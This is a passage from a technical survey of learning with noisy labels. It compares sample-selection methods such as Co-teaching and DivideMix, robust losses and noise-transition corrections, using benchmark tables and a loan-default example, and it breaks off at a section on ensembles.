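| SIMIFEAT | 79.2 | 70.3 | 48.2 |
| LEMoN | 78.4 | 79.4 | 42.5 |
| DeFT | 75.0 | 71.7 | 24.7 |

Pretrained features were better than the area under the margin at finding wrong labels in everyday photographs, but worse in medical images. Li and colleagues attribute such poor results to pretrained models' limited ability to represent specialised subjects. If a model's features do not distinguish a melanoma from a harmless mole, the two classes overlap in those features, and correct labels look wrong.

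Signed entropy scored highest throughout, but it also benefited from CLIP, which Li and colleagues trained further on the noisy labels. With an ordinary image network, its score on the skin images fell to 57.6, almost the same as the score for area under the margin. On prostate tissue with the same kind of noise, it still led clearly, 75.6 to 68.3. The artificial noise in these tests depended only on the true class. Li and colleagues also excluded images with ambiguous labels or disagreement between annotators, as well as chest X-rays with uncertain labels.

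## Can a network train only on the labels it trusts?

A network can select training examples as it learns, by keeping those with low loss and either ignoring the rest or using them without their labels. Such methods tolerate a lot of label noise when the wrong labels are spread across classes. They can do worse than ordinary training when many wrong labels name the same class, because the network learns to predict that class early and the wrong labels then have low loss.

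### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks of the same design that start from different random weights. For each small batch of examples, the method works as follows:

1. Each network calculates its loss on every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects the examples with the lowest loss.
3. Each network updates its weights using only the examples that the other one selected.

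The share of each batch that the networks keep depends on the epoch T and the assumed noise rate τ:

share kept = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

If the assumed noise rate is 50%, the networks keep 95% of each batch in the first epoch, 75% in the fifth and 50% from the tenth onwards. They can safely use nearly all the data at first because they have not yet begun to memorise wrong labels. By the time they would begin to, they are dropping half of each batch, which matches the expected share of wrong labels.

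The second network is meant to stop mistakes from reinforcing themselves. Suppose a single network accidentally selects a picture of a bird labelled "dog". Training on the picture lowers its loss, so the network selects it again. With two networks, the first passes the picture to the second. If the second still has a high loss on the picture, it does not pass it back, and the first network stops learning from that label. This works only if the networks make different mistakes.

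The original experiments used a nine-layer network. The table gives its test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs. The tested version of MentorNet uses a single network to select low-loss examples.

| Noise | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50% symmetric | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45% pairflip | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

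Han and colleagues gave Co-teaching the true noise rate, which a user would have to estimate. On MNIST digits with 45% pairflip noise, accuracy was 87.6% when the method dropped 45% of each batch, 66.7% when it dropped half that share, 97.9% when it dropped 1.25 times that share and 69.5% when it dropped 1.5 times that share. Dropping a quarter more helps because some wrong labels remain among the 55% of examples with the lowest loss.

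*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) criticises methods that select examples within each batch for assuming that every batch has the same share of wrong labels. With 20% noise and batches of 100, about one batch in eight contains at least 25 wrong labels. Co-teaching would drop only 20 examples from such a batch, so at least five wrong labels would remain even if it ranked the examples perfectly.

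When classes overlap, Co-teaching can discard correct labels. If 30% of loan applicants with identical features truly default, and someone mistakes this for label noise and applies Co-teaching, the method drops the "defaulted" labels and the network predicts almost no risk of default for the whole group.

### DivideMix

Co-teaching needs an assumed noise rate and does not use the examples it drops. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) estimates from the losses which labels are wrong, and continues to train on those images without their labels.

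Two networks first learn from all the labels during a warm-up, which lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10. In every later epoch, the method calculates each network's loss on every training example and fits a mixture of two normal curves to that network's losses. The curve with the lower mean represents correct labels. An example's clean probability, w, is the probability that its loss came from that curve. If the curves have equal weight, means of 0.1 and 0.6, and standard deviations of 0.1, w is 0.92 for an example with a loss of 0.3 and 0.08 for one with a loss of 0.4.

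The method usually sets aside the label of any example with w below 0.5 but keeps the image. As in Co-teaching, each network uses the division the other produced.

The rest is semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples. For an image that keeps its label, the network trains towards a compromise between the label and its own prediction:

w × observed label + (1 − w) × prediction

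Suppose a photograph labelled "dog" has w = 0.7, and the network gives "dog" 20% and "cat" 80%. The compromise is 76% "dog" and 24% "cat". The method then sharpens these probabilities by squaring and rescaling them to add up to 1, which raises "dog" to 91%. An image without a label receives the average prediction of both networks, sharpened in the same way. The method then trains on MixUp blends of the images and their labels. A term in the loss pushes the average prediction towards equal class shares, which suits CIFAR-10 but could do harm in data where one class is rare.

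The warm-up can fail if the wrong labels follow a pattern. With 40% asymmetric noise, in which labels change only to similar classes, the networks quickly learned the wrong labels and became overconfident. Most losses were then close to zero, so the mixture could not separate correct labels from wrong ones. Li and colleagues added a penalty for confident predictions during the warm-up, which spread the losses out again.

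The next table shows the original CIFAR-10 results, using the best test accuracy from any epoch. "Symmetric" noise here replaces a label with a randomly chosen class, which can be the original one, so at a nominal noise rate of 80%, 72% of labels are wrong.

| Noise | Ordinary training | MixUp alone | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 86.8% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 50% symmetric | 79.4% | 87.1% | 94.6% |
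| 80% symmetric | 62.9% | 71.6% | 93.2% |
| 40% asymmetric | 85.0% | – | 93.4% |

At 20% noise, MixUp alone did almost as well as DivideMix, but only at its best epoch. Over the last ten epochs, its accuracy averaged 92.3%, compared with 95.7% for DivideMix. At higher noise levels, DivideMix was much more accurate even at the best epoch.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. At 20% symmetric noise, predicting with one of the two networks instead of averaging both lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 95.2%. Training a single network on its own divisions gave 95.0%, so exchanging divisions contributed only about 0.2 points. On CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, the exchange contributed 1.6 points. At 40% asymmetric noise, leaving out the compromise labels lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 87.7%.

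### Early-learning regularisation

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, object that the network already predicts most low-loss examples well, so training on them teaches it little. Their method keeps every example and label, but adds a term to the loss that holds the network to its earlier predictions. For each example, the term is λ ln(1 − s), where λ sets its strength and s is the sum, over all classes, of the predicted probability times a running average of the network's past predictions for that class. Suppose the running average for a bird labelled "dog" is 90% "bird" and 10% "dog", and λ is 3. If the network switched from predicting 90% "bird" to 90% "dog", ordinary cross-entropy loss would fall from 2.30 to 0.11. With the extra term, the total loss would rise from −2.84 to −0.49, so training does not favour the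 switch. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy from 80.1% to 90.1%. An extended version, ELR+, adds a second network, MixUp and weight averaging, and about matched DivideMix on Clothing1M (74.8% each). The method still depends on good early predictions, because the term also preserves early mistakes.

### Results on human labels

Wei and colleagues compared these methods on the human labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, using the same type of network for each. Co-teaching+ is a later variant of Co-teaching that focuses on examples where the two networks disagree. The table also includes results with the original, nearly clean labels.

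| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.9% | 87.8% | 77.7% | 76.7% | 55.5% |
| Co-teaching+ | 92.4% | 90.6% | 83.3% | 71.0% | 57.9% |
| ELR+ | 95.4% | 94.8% | 91.1% | 78.6% | 66.7% |
| DivideMix | 95.4% | 95.0% | 92.6% | 76.9% | 71.1% |

Some of the gains do not come from handling label noise, since DivideMix and ELR+ also beat ordinary training by 2.5 points on clean CIFAR-10 labels. Selection can also hurt performance when it is unnecessary, as on clean CIFAR-100 labels, where Co-teaching+ scored 5.7 points below ordinary training.

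On CIFAR-10, most methods handled human labeling errors less well than artificial ones. Wei and colleagues created artificial noise with the same class-level error rates as the set of human labels in which 40% are wrong. Accuracy was lower with the human labels than with the artificial noise, by 9.0 points for ordinary training, 2.6 for Co-teaching+ and 0.3 for DivideMix.

DivideMix still ranks near the top in some comparisons from 2025. On CIFAR-100N, *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 72.3% for its own method, 71.1% for DivideMix and 66.7% for ELR+. But the DivideMix and ELR+ figures match those of Wei and colleagues to the second decimal, as do the Co-teaching+ and ELR+ results in *ε-Softmax* (2025). Both papers also report accuracy at the best epoch, which a user without clean test labels could not identify.

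Newer methods appear to have a much larger lead in *Leveraging Dissimilarity Invariance as a Robust Anchor for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026). On the CIFAR-10N label set with 40% wrong labels, its best method scores 93.5%, DivideMix 89.2% and the original Co-teaching 62.3%. On CIFAR-100N, the figures are 66.3%, 55.2% and 40.5%. However, DivideMix scored 16 points higher on CIFAR-100N in Wei and colleagues' comparison, which puts it above even the new method's 66.3%. The results therefore differ more between experiments than between the leading methods. Newer methods probably have a small advantage over DivideMix, and in both sets of results DivideMix is well ahead of Co-teaching or its variant.

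### Labels from degraded images

Researchers can't control the errors people make when labeling, so they also generate errors themselves. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) created the pseudo-label benchmark by training "rater" models on part of a dataset and using their predictions to label the rest. Weaker raters make more mistakes, mostly on images that are hard to classify. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Co-teaching and three other methods usually improved on ordinary training by less with these errors than with random errors at the same rate. On an ImageNet version, none of the methods tested did significantly better than ordinary training.

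In the benchmark by Islam and colleagues, the label errors come instead from models classifying degraded images. For CIFAR-10, they applied 15 kinds of degradation at three levels of severity, ran four varied models on the results, and gave each image the label from one model chosen at random. This produced 45 sets of 22,500 labelled images, with noise rates from 8% to 75%. The full benchmark has 90 sets, including handwritten digits and census records, but the tests of learning methods cover only CIFAR-10.

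A new network then learned from these labels, using either the original clean images or the degraded ones. The table shows accuracy on clean test data, averaged over three runs, after training on clean images.

| Source of wrong labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-label, low | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
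| Pseudo-label, medium | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| Pseudo-label, high | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Severe contrast loss | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Severe pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Moderate glass blur | 64.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 29.9% |

At noise rates of about 10% to 20%, the two benchmarks gave similar results. At about 47%, replacing the pseudo-label errors with errors from contrast loss lowered accuracy by 4 points for ordinary training and 23 points for Co-teaching.

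### Why mislabelled examples became easy to fit

Heavy degradation often makes the labelling models overuse one class, which Islam and colleagues call an attractor class. They measure how much its share of the labels grows and how many of the images with that label truly belong to it. The last column shows the attractor's share of all wrong labels, calculated from these figures by assuming that each class originally makes up a tenth of the images.

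| Source of wrong labels | Attractor | Increase in its share of labels | Images with that label that belong to the class | Share of all wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-label, high | Truck | 8 points | 38.8% | 23% |
| Severe contrast loss | Cat | 19 points | 26.2% | 45% |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | Frog | 22 points | 24.1% | 49% |
| Severe pixelation | Truck | 20 points | 27.3% | 37% |
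| Moderate glass blur | Frog | 30 points | 19.9% | 50% |

After severe contrast loss, about 29% of all labels are "cat", and nearly three quarters of those are wrong. A network that had learned only how common each label is would give every image a 29% probability of "cat" and about 8% for each other class. Its loss would be 1.24 on every "cat" label and about 2.5 on the others. If it then kept the 53% of examples with the lowest loss, it would keep every "cat" label, which would make up more than half of its training data. Both Co-teaching networks learn from the same labels and share this bias, so exchanging examples does not correct it. DivideMix has the same weakness because it assigns wrong labels with low losses to the curve meant for correct ones.

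Islam and colleagues also point out that a wrong label can fit the degraded image, as with the faded dog that resembles a black cat, so a network can learn the label from the image. This made Co-teaching less accurate under contrast loss, where training on degraded images instead of clean ones lowered its accuracy from 42.8% to 22.1%. But it cannot fully explain Co-teaching's failure, since the method also failed when it trained on clean images. With Gaussian noise, its accuracy was almost the same whether it trained on clean or degraded images (44.9% and 44.7%).

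When Islam and colleagues kept only the images that all four models had first labelled correctly, loss of contrast still made 43.7% of labels wrong, so the errors did not arise simply because the images were ambiguous to begin with. Co-teaching scored 47.3% on the clean images, compared with 57.2% for ordinary training.

### Reasons for caution

In this study, DivideMix scored only 69.2% with 10.8% noise, 15 points below ordinary training. In the original experiments, it reached 96.1% with 20% symmetric noise and 95.0% on human labels with 9% errors. The smaller training set may explain part of the gap, but ordinary training scored only a few points lower than in those experiments. Islam and colleagues do not report the design of the networks they trained or the number of epochs, whereas Li and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and tuned the weight given to unlabelled images. The low scores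 may therefore reflect the set-up more than the label noise.

The Co-teaching result is more convincing. Co-teaching beat ordinary training by 1 to 5 points in every setting with up to about 20% noise, and by 2.5 points on the pseudo-label benchmark, which had 47.8% noise. It did worse than ordinary training only on the heavily degraded sets, including one with almost the same noise rate as the pseudo-label benchmark.

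It is less clear how often real labels have such strong attractors. Islam and colleagues report that, at about 47% noise, the average distance from the human labels in CIFAR-10H is 0.49 for their labels and 0.74 for the pseudo-labels (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap). But the two figures are probably not comparable. The 0.74 is the same as a figure that Gu and colleagues published after increasing the share of human errors to match the noise in their benchmark. Islam and colleagues describe no such adjustment, and their distances closely follow the noise rate, as expected if nearly all the human labels they used were correct.

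People also favour some labels, but the effect in CIFAR-100N is weaker than the effect of contrast loss. Workers used "man" at least 750 times for a class with 500 images, while contrast loss almost tripled the number of "cat" labels. Clerks could create a stronger bias if they entered "repaid" whenever they could not read a form. Comparing the label counts with reliable outside figures, such as the bank's total number of defaults, could reveal this bias before a selection method starts to discard the correct labels.

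## Can the training objective be made robust to wrong labels?

Instead of selecting which labels to trust, we can keep every example and change the loss so that the classifier with the lowest loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on the true labels. A suitable loss achieves this for symmetric noise without knowing the noise rate, but the usual methods for class-conditional noise need the transition matrix. Both guarantees assume unlimited data, and a large network with a limited training set can still memorise wrong labels.

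### Losses that add up to a constant

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a condition that makes a loss robust to symmetric noise. They call a loss symmetric if its values under the K possible labels add up to the same constant C for every prediction.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a prediction has loss L on the true label, so that its losses on the other K − 1 labels add up to C − L. Symmetric noise at rate r keeps the true label with probability 1 − r and replaces it with each of the others with probability r/(K − 1). The average loss on the observed label is therefore

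(1 − r)L + r(C − L)/(K − 1) = rC/(K − 1) + (1 − rK/(K − 1))L

The first term is the same for every classifier. The second is the true loss times a constant, which is positive as long as r is below (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes. The noise therefore doesn't change which classifier has the lowest average loss. This holds even if the classes overlap and the classifier has to be a straight line.

Counting errors meets the condition, because a predicted class is wrong for exactly K − 1 of the K labels. But a small change in a network's weights usually leaves the error count unchanged, so the count can't be used to guide training. Absolute error is a smooth alternative that equals 2 − 2u for a label with predicted probability u. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the K losses always add up to 2K − 2. Cross-entropy fails the condition. With three classes, its losses add up to 3.3 for a prediction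 that gives each class a third, and to 9.2 for one that gives 98% to one class and 1% to each of the others.

On MNIST digits with 60% symmetric noise, a network trained with absolute error reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for cross-entropy. The guarantee is narrower for class-conditional noise. It requires that each class receive its own label more often than any particular wrong one, and that some classifier have zero loss on the true labels. The second condition rules out class overlap.

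### The price of robustness

Absolute error gives little weight to an example whose label has a low predicted probability. This protects the network from wrong labels, but it also slows learning from correct ones. The table shows how strongly one example pulls up the logit of its own label. Absolute error is halved here, to 1 − u, so the columns are comparable.

| Predicted probability of the label | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy (q = 0.7) | Absolute error |
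|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

An untrained network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 1%, so the gradient from each correct label is initially about 100 times smaller under absolute error than under cross-entropy. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) measures the effect on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. A network trained with absolute error never got above 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven.

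Training with absolute error also produces poor probabilities. If 30% of a group of loan applicants default, the average loss is lowest when the network gives "repaid" a probability of 100%, even though every label is correct. Ghosh and colleagues state in an appendix that the true posterior is the best prediction, but they calculate the distance from the posterior instead of the average loss over the labels.

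Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise, generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − u^q)/q

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half the absolute error. For ten classes and q = 0.7, the losses over all labels sum to between 11.4 and 12.9, so the symmetry condition nearly holds. Larger values of q delay memorisation but make fitting harder.

In a truncated version, an example has no effect on the network when its label's predicted probability is 50% or less, so the method becomes a form of selection. This version can also help when some training images belong to none of the permitted classes. When such images made up 40% of a CIFAR-10 training set, it reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for cross-entropy.

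### Correcting the loss with a known matrix

If the error rates are known, the loss can allow for them explicitly. Suppose that clerks enter a share a of defaulted loans as "repaid" and a share b of repaid loans as "defaulted". Let L₁ be the ordinary loss of a prediction if the label is "defaulted", and L₀ its loss if the label is "repaid". Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to replace these with corrected losses:

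- for the label "defaulted": ((1 − b)L₁ − aL₀)/(1 − a − b)
- for the label "repaid": ((1 − a)L₀ − bL₁)/(1 − a − b)

The corrected loss, averaged over the clerks' errors, equals the ordinary loss on the true label. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extended this to any number of classes by multiplying the list of losses by the inverse of the transition matrix, a method they call backward correction.

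Their other method, forward correction, changes the predictions instead. It multiplies the predicted probabilities of the true classes by the transition matrix to get predicted probabilities of the observed labels, then applies the ordinary loss to those.

For example, suppose clerks record 40% of defaulted loans as "repaid" and never make the opposite mistake. If a network gives a loan a 90% probability of default, forward correction converts this into a 54% probability of the label "defaulted" (0.9 × 0.6) and a 46% probability of the label "repaid".

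| Observed label | Ordinary loss | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 0.11 | −1.36 | 0.62 |
| Repaid | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.78 |

If the loan really defaulted, the average backward-corrected loss is 0.6 × (−1.36) + 0.4 × 2.30, or about 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss on the correct label. The forward-corrected loss doesn't average to the ordinary loss in this way, but its average over many loans is lowest when the model predicts the true posterior. In a group where half of the loans default, 30% are labeled "defaulted", and the prediction p that minimizes the average loss satisfies 0.6p = 0.3, so p is 50%.

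The negative loss in the table points to a practical weakness of backward correction. As the predicted probability of default approaches 100%, the corrected loss on the label "defaulted" falls without limit, so a network can keep lowering its training loss by making its predictions more extreme. Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction generally did better, but it needs a network flexible enough to represent the true posterior, whereas the equality behind backward correction holds for any prediction.

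Both corrections, unlike absolute error, allow for class overlap and estimate the true probabilities. In the running example with 40% of positives mislabelled, they would move the boundary from 0.80 back to 0, given enough data.

### Estimating the matrix

Users rarely know the matrix, so Patrini and colleagues estimate it by extending the anchor-point method to many classes. They first train a network on the noisy labels without correction. For each class, they then find the example to which the network gives the highest probability of that class, and use all the probabilities predicted for that example as the class's row of the matrix. If the bank's loan with the highest predicted probability of the label "defaulted" has a probability of 60%, they estimate that clerks mislabel 40% of defaults.

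The estimate depends on the network's most extreme predictions, which memorisation can distort. If the network has memorised some labels and gives one loan a 90% probability of the label "defaulted", the estimated label error rate is 10% instead of 40%, and the correction is too weak. In the running example, the boundary would then be at 0.55 and the classifier's error rate would be 19.3%, compared with 22.9% without correction and 15.9% with the true matrix. If the highest predicted probability were only 48%, the estimated label error rate would be 52% and the correction would be too strong, but the classifier's error rate would rise only to 16.4%.

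With many classes, the harm from estimation errors can outweigh the benefit of the correction. Zhang and Sabuncu compared the methods on CIFAR images at a nominal noise rate of 40%, using noisy validation data to choose the best epoch. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with class-conditional noise, only five of the ten classes had wrong labels.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Absolute error | Generalised cross-entropy | Forward, true matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
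|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 81.9% | 67.0% | 87.1% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, class-conditional | 80.1% | 45.5% | 76.7% | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 48.2% | 9.0% | 61.8% | 54.7% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, class-conditional | 42.7% | 8.2% | 47.2% | 70.8% | 34.4% |

Generalised cross-entropy did best with symmetric noise, and forward correction with the true matrix did best with class-conditional noise. On CIFAR-100, forward correction with an estimated matrix did worse than no correction. That matrix has 10,000 entries, and the training set has only about 450 images per class.

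*L_DMI* (2019) avoids the estimation step by using a loss based on the determinant of a table that records how often each predicted class occurs with each observed label. Class-conditional noise multiplies this determinant by a constant, so the noise doesn't change which classifier scores best, and training doesn't require knowing the constant.

### Memorisation with the true matrix

Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, trained networks for a long time using forward correction with the true matrix. The networks' accuracy at first rose above that of ordinarily trained networks, then fell to match it.

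This happens because a large network can fit each example separately. In the loan example, the predicted probability of the label "repaid" is the probability that the loan was repaid plus 0.4 times the probability that it defaulted. This sum is highest when the network assigns repayment a probability of 1. The network therefore minimizes training loss by copying every observed label, as in ordinary training. Zhang and Sabuncu had already made this argument in 2018. The guarantee for forward correction still holds, but it concerns the average over all possible labels for an example, and the training set usually contains only one label per example.

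The training loss can show when a network starts memorising wrong labels. With two classes that do not overlap and 20% symmetric noise, a network that predicts every true class with certainty has an average forward-corrected loss of 0.50, while one that copies the observed labels has a loss of 0.22. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (Toner and Storkey, 2023) therefore sets a lower bound on the training loss, based on the lowest loss achievable without memorising.

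How far accuracy falls depends on how long training runs. In *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained with the true matrix for 200 epochs in five settings, and final accuracy was only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower than with early stopping. On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, it was 68.4% after the full run, 72.0% with early stopping and 71.7% with a bound on the loss. Accuracy therefore doesn't always collapse completely in a run of ordinary length, and early stopping prevents much of the drop.

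Feng and colleagues also combined forward correction with self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, and with MixUp. The results are competitive with selection methods only in some settings, although the paper calls them "fully competitive". With 90% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on frozen features reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for DivideMix. At 50% noise, their better version reached 88.8% and DivideMix 94.6%. On Clothing1M, their method reached 72.2% and DivideMix 74.8%.

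### When ignoring the noise is enough

Zhu and colleagues, in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, question whether the loss needs changing at all. Their proof that ignoring noise is close to the best worst-case strategy relies on a measure they call relative signal strength. For two classes, with true posterior p and observed-label posterior q, it is

(q − ½)/(p − ½)

or zero if the noise has changed the more likely class. With 20% symmetric noise, it is 0.6 everywhere. If 40% of positives are mislabelled, it is 0.18 where p is 0.98 and zero where p is 0.7.

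For any positive threshold κ, a classifier's excess error on the true labels is at most its excess error on the noisy labels divided by κ, plus the share of examples with a signal of κ or less. Under 20% symmetric noise, a classifier within 3 percentage points of the best possible error rate on the noisy labels is therefore within 5 points of the best possible rate on the true ones. Where the signal is zero, noisy labels alone cannot guarantee good predictions. Im and Grigas had proved a similar limit for two classes.

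Zhu and colleagues also prove that noise is guaranteed to leave the best predictions unchanged, however much the classes overlap, only if at every point the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes and occur at a rate below (K − 1)/K. If the classes don't overlap, even instance-dependent noise leaves the best predictions unchanged, as long as the correct label is still the most common one at every point.

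With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training with cross-entropy or generalised cross-entropy also leads the network to predict the most common label for each input, so a robust loss does not improve accuracy over ordinary training. A robust loss helps by slowing memorisation and by protecting models too simple to represent the best boundary.

Zhu and colleagues accept that a large network trained from scratch will overfit if the noise is ignored. They instead take features from a model pretrained without the noisy labels and fit a linear classifier to them, ignoring the noise. They used DINOv2 features and tuned the classifier on noisy labels alone. The table compares their results on human labels with published figures for DivideMix and ProMix, the method that previously had the best scores on these three label sets.

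| Method | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 95.0% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| ProMix | 97.7% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 98.7% | 95.7% | 83.2% |

Much of the advantage probably comes from DINOv2, which was pretrained on a large collection of other images, so the table is not a fair comparison of ways to handle noise. It does show that good pretrained features may make a complicated method unnecessary. The same approach could do much worse on images that such models represent poorly, such as some medical images.

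Training that ignores the noise also makes no use of known noise rates. Feng and colleagues found that forward correction with the true noise matrix still improved accuracy on frozen features, especially at high noise rates, and improved calibration more consistently than accuracy. This is consistent with the worst-case theorem, which covers learners that have only the noisy labels. A bank that knows how often its clerks miss a default should use that rate, particularly if it sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities.

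### New losses in 2026

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, show how to make any loss symmetric. They subtract the average of the losses over all K labels, so that what remains always adds up to zero. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives

−(logit of the label) + (average of all logits)

Every example then produces the same size of gradient on its label's logit, however low the predicted probability, which avoids the slow start of absolute error. But the loss has no lower limit, so the method has to rescale the logits to keep them from growing indefinitely. A version called α-MAE mixes this loss with absolute error.

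On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, α-MAE reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for absolute error and 77.3% for cross-entropy. With 40% symmetric noise, it reached 65.9%, ahead of generalised cross-entropy (56.4%) and the best earlier robust loss in the comparison (61.8%). On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, it reached 59.4%, compared with 56.4% for that earlier loss.

The general guarantee, however, covers only symmetric noise. With 40% class-conditional noise, α-MAE scored 42.0%, below the 45.5% for cross-entropy. When the researchers kept the learning rate constant for most of the run instead of lowering it gradually, α-MAE rose to 65.0% and cross-entropy to only 49.1%. The schedule therefore mattered more than most differences between losses.

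*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) builds losses from a function of a single probability. One construction takes the function's value for the observed label and subtracts τ times its average over the other labels. At τ = 1, this is the symmetrised loss of Lemire Paquin and colleagues multiplied by K/(K − 1). Another construction compares the observed label with each of the other classes in turn, because a network that memorises one wrong label may also raise the probabilities of other wrong classes. In tests on human labels, a combination of the two constructions did better than either alone.

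Hu and Ma also use a weaker condition than symmetry. The average loss only has to be lowest when the network gives the most common label a probability of 100%. The proof of robustness assumes that each example has one certain true class, so it does not cover class overlap. Hu and Ma also show that older robust losses, including generalised cross-entropy, can stop improving or lose accuracy late in training on CIFAR-100.

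The method of Zhang, Li and colleagues strengthens forward correction. In the loan example, suppose the network gives a 90% probability of default to a loan labelled "repaid". Given the clerks' error rates, the probability that the loan actually defaulted is 0.9 × 0.4/(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1), or 78%. Forward correction still pulls the prediction towards "repaid", but with a strength of 0.12 rather than the 0.90 of ordinary training. The new method adds a pull towards "defaulted", which grows with the gap between the most probable true class and the next.

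With the true matrix, this raised accuracy by 2.5 to 7.0 points over forward correction trained for the full 200 epochs, but by only 0.7 to 2.5 points over forward correction with MixUp and early stopping. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, accuracy was 75.4% with the true matrix and 71.6% with an estimated one. On CIFAR-100N, the method raised accuracy by 1.4 points, to 60.0%. The researchers chose its settings using 1,000 clean images. The method assumes class-conditional noise and has no new guarantee about the final classifier. Where classes overlap, the extra pull may also make the predicted probabilities too extreme.

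Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, add a term that can be used with any loss and needs no matrix. The term rewards a larger margin, which is the probability of the observed label minus the highest probability of any other class, but gives less weight to examples with the smallest margins in each batch. In a test with 20% noise, the method down-weighted 15% of examples, and over 78% of these had wrong labels. These made up nearly 60% of all the wrong labels, while only about 4% of the correct labels were down-weighted.

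The added term raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across three image datasets with 20% artificial noise and four losses, with gains from 0.02 to 3.4 points. It also raised the accuracy of the linear classifier on DINOv2 features from 95.7% to 97.2% on the worst CIFAR-10N labels and from 83.2% to 84.0% on CIFAR-100N. Shi and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any label noise, but it includes the average distance between the noisy and true label distributions, which more data does not shrink. The bound therefore does not guarantee that the method finds the best classifier.

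### Instance-dependent noise

Robust losses keep much less of their advantage when label errors depend on the example. On CIFAR-10, α-MAE scored 88.2% with 40% symmetric noise but 81.3% with human labels, 40% of which were wrong. Part of that drop may come from people confusing particular pairs of classes rather than from errors that depend on the individual image.

Ghosh and colleagues give a partial guarantee for noise rates that vary between examples. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes and some classifier has zero loss on the true labels, training with a symmetric loss still finds such a classifier. If the lowest possible loss on the true labels is above zero, the learned classifier's loss can be up to 1/(1 − Kr/(K − 1)) times that minimum, where K is the number of classes and r is the highest noise rate at any point. With two classes and a highest rate of 40%, it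 can be up to five times the minimum.

Forward and backward correction would remain valid if each example's transition matrix were known, but the noisy labels alone are not enough to determine those matrices. Using one average matrix instead can make the correction too strong in some places and too weak in others. Suppose that clerks mislabel 40% of defaults on average, but 10% in one group of loans and 70% in another, and that half of the loans in each group default. The label "defaulted" then appears on 45% of the first group and 15% of the second. Correcting with the average rate gives estimated default rates of 75% and 25%, when the true rate is 50% in both groups, so the bank would overcharge the first group and undercharge the second.

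## Do ensembles resist label noise?

An ensemble combines the predictions of several classifiers, usually by a vote. If the members train on different samples or use different algorithms, scattered wrong labels usually harm their vote less than they harm a single classifier, but voting can't correct a mistake that most members share. AdaBoost, an ensemble method that trains each member to concentrate on the examples earlier members got wrong, often does worse than a single classifier when labels are noisy.

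### When a vote helps

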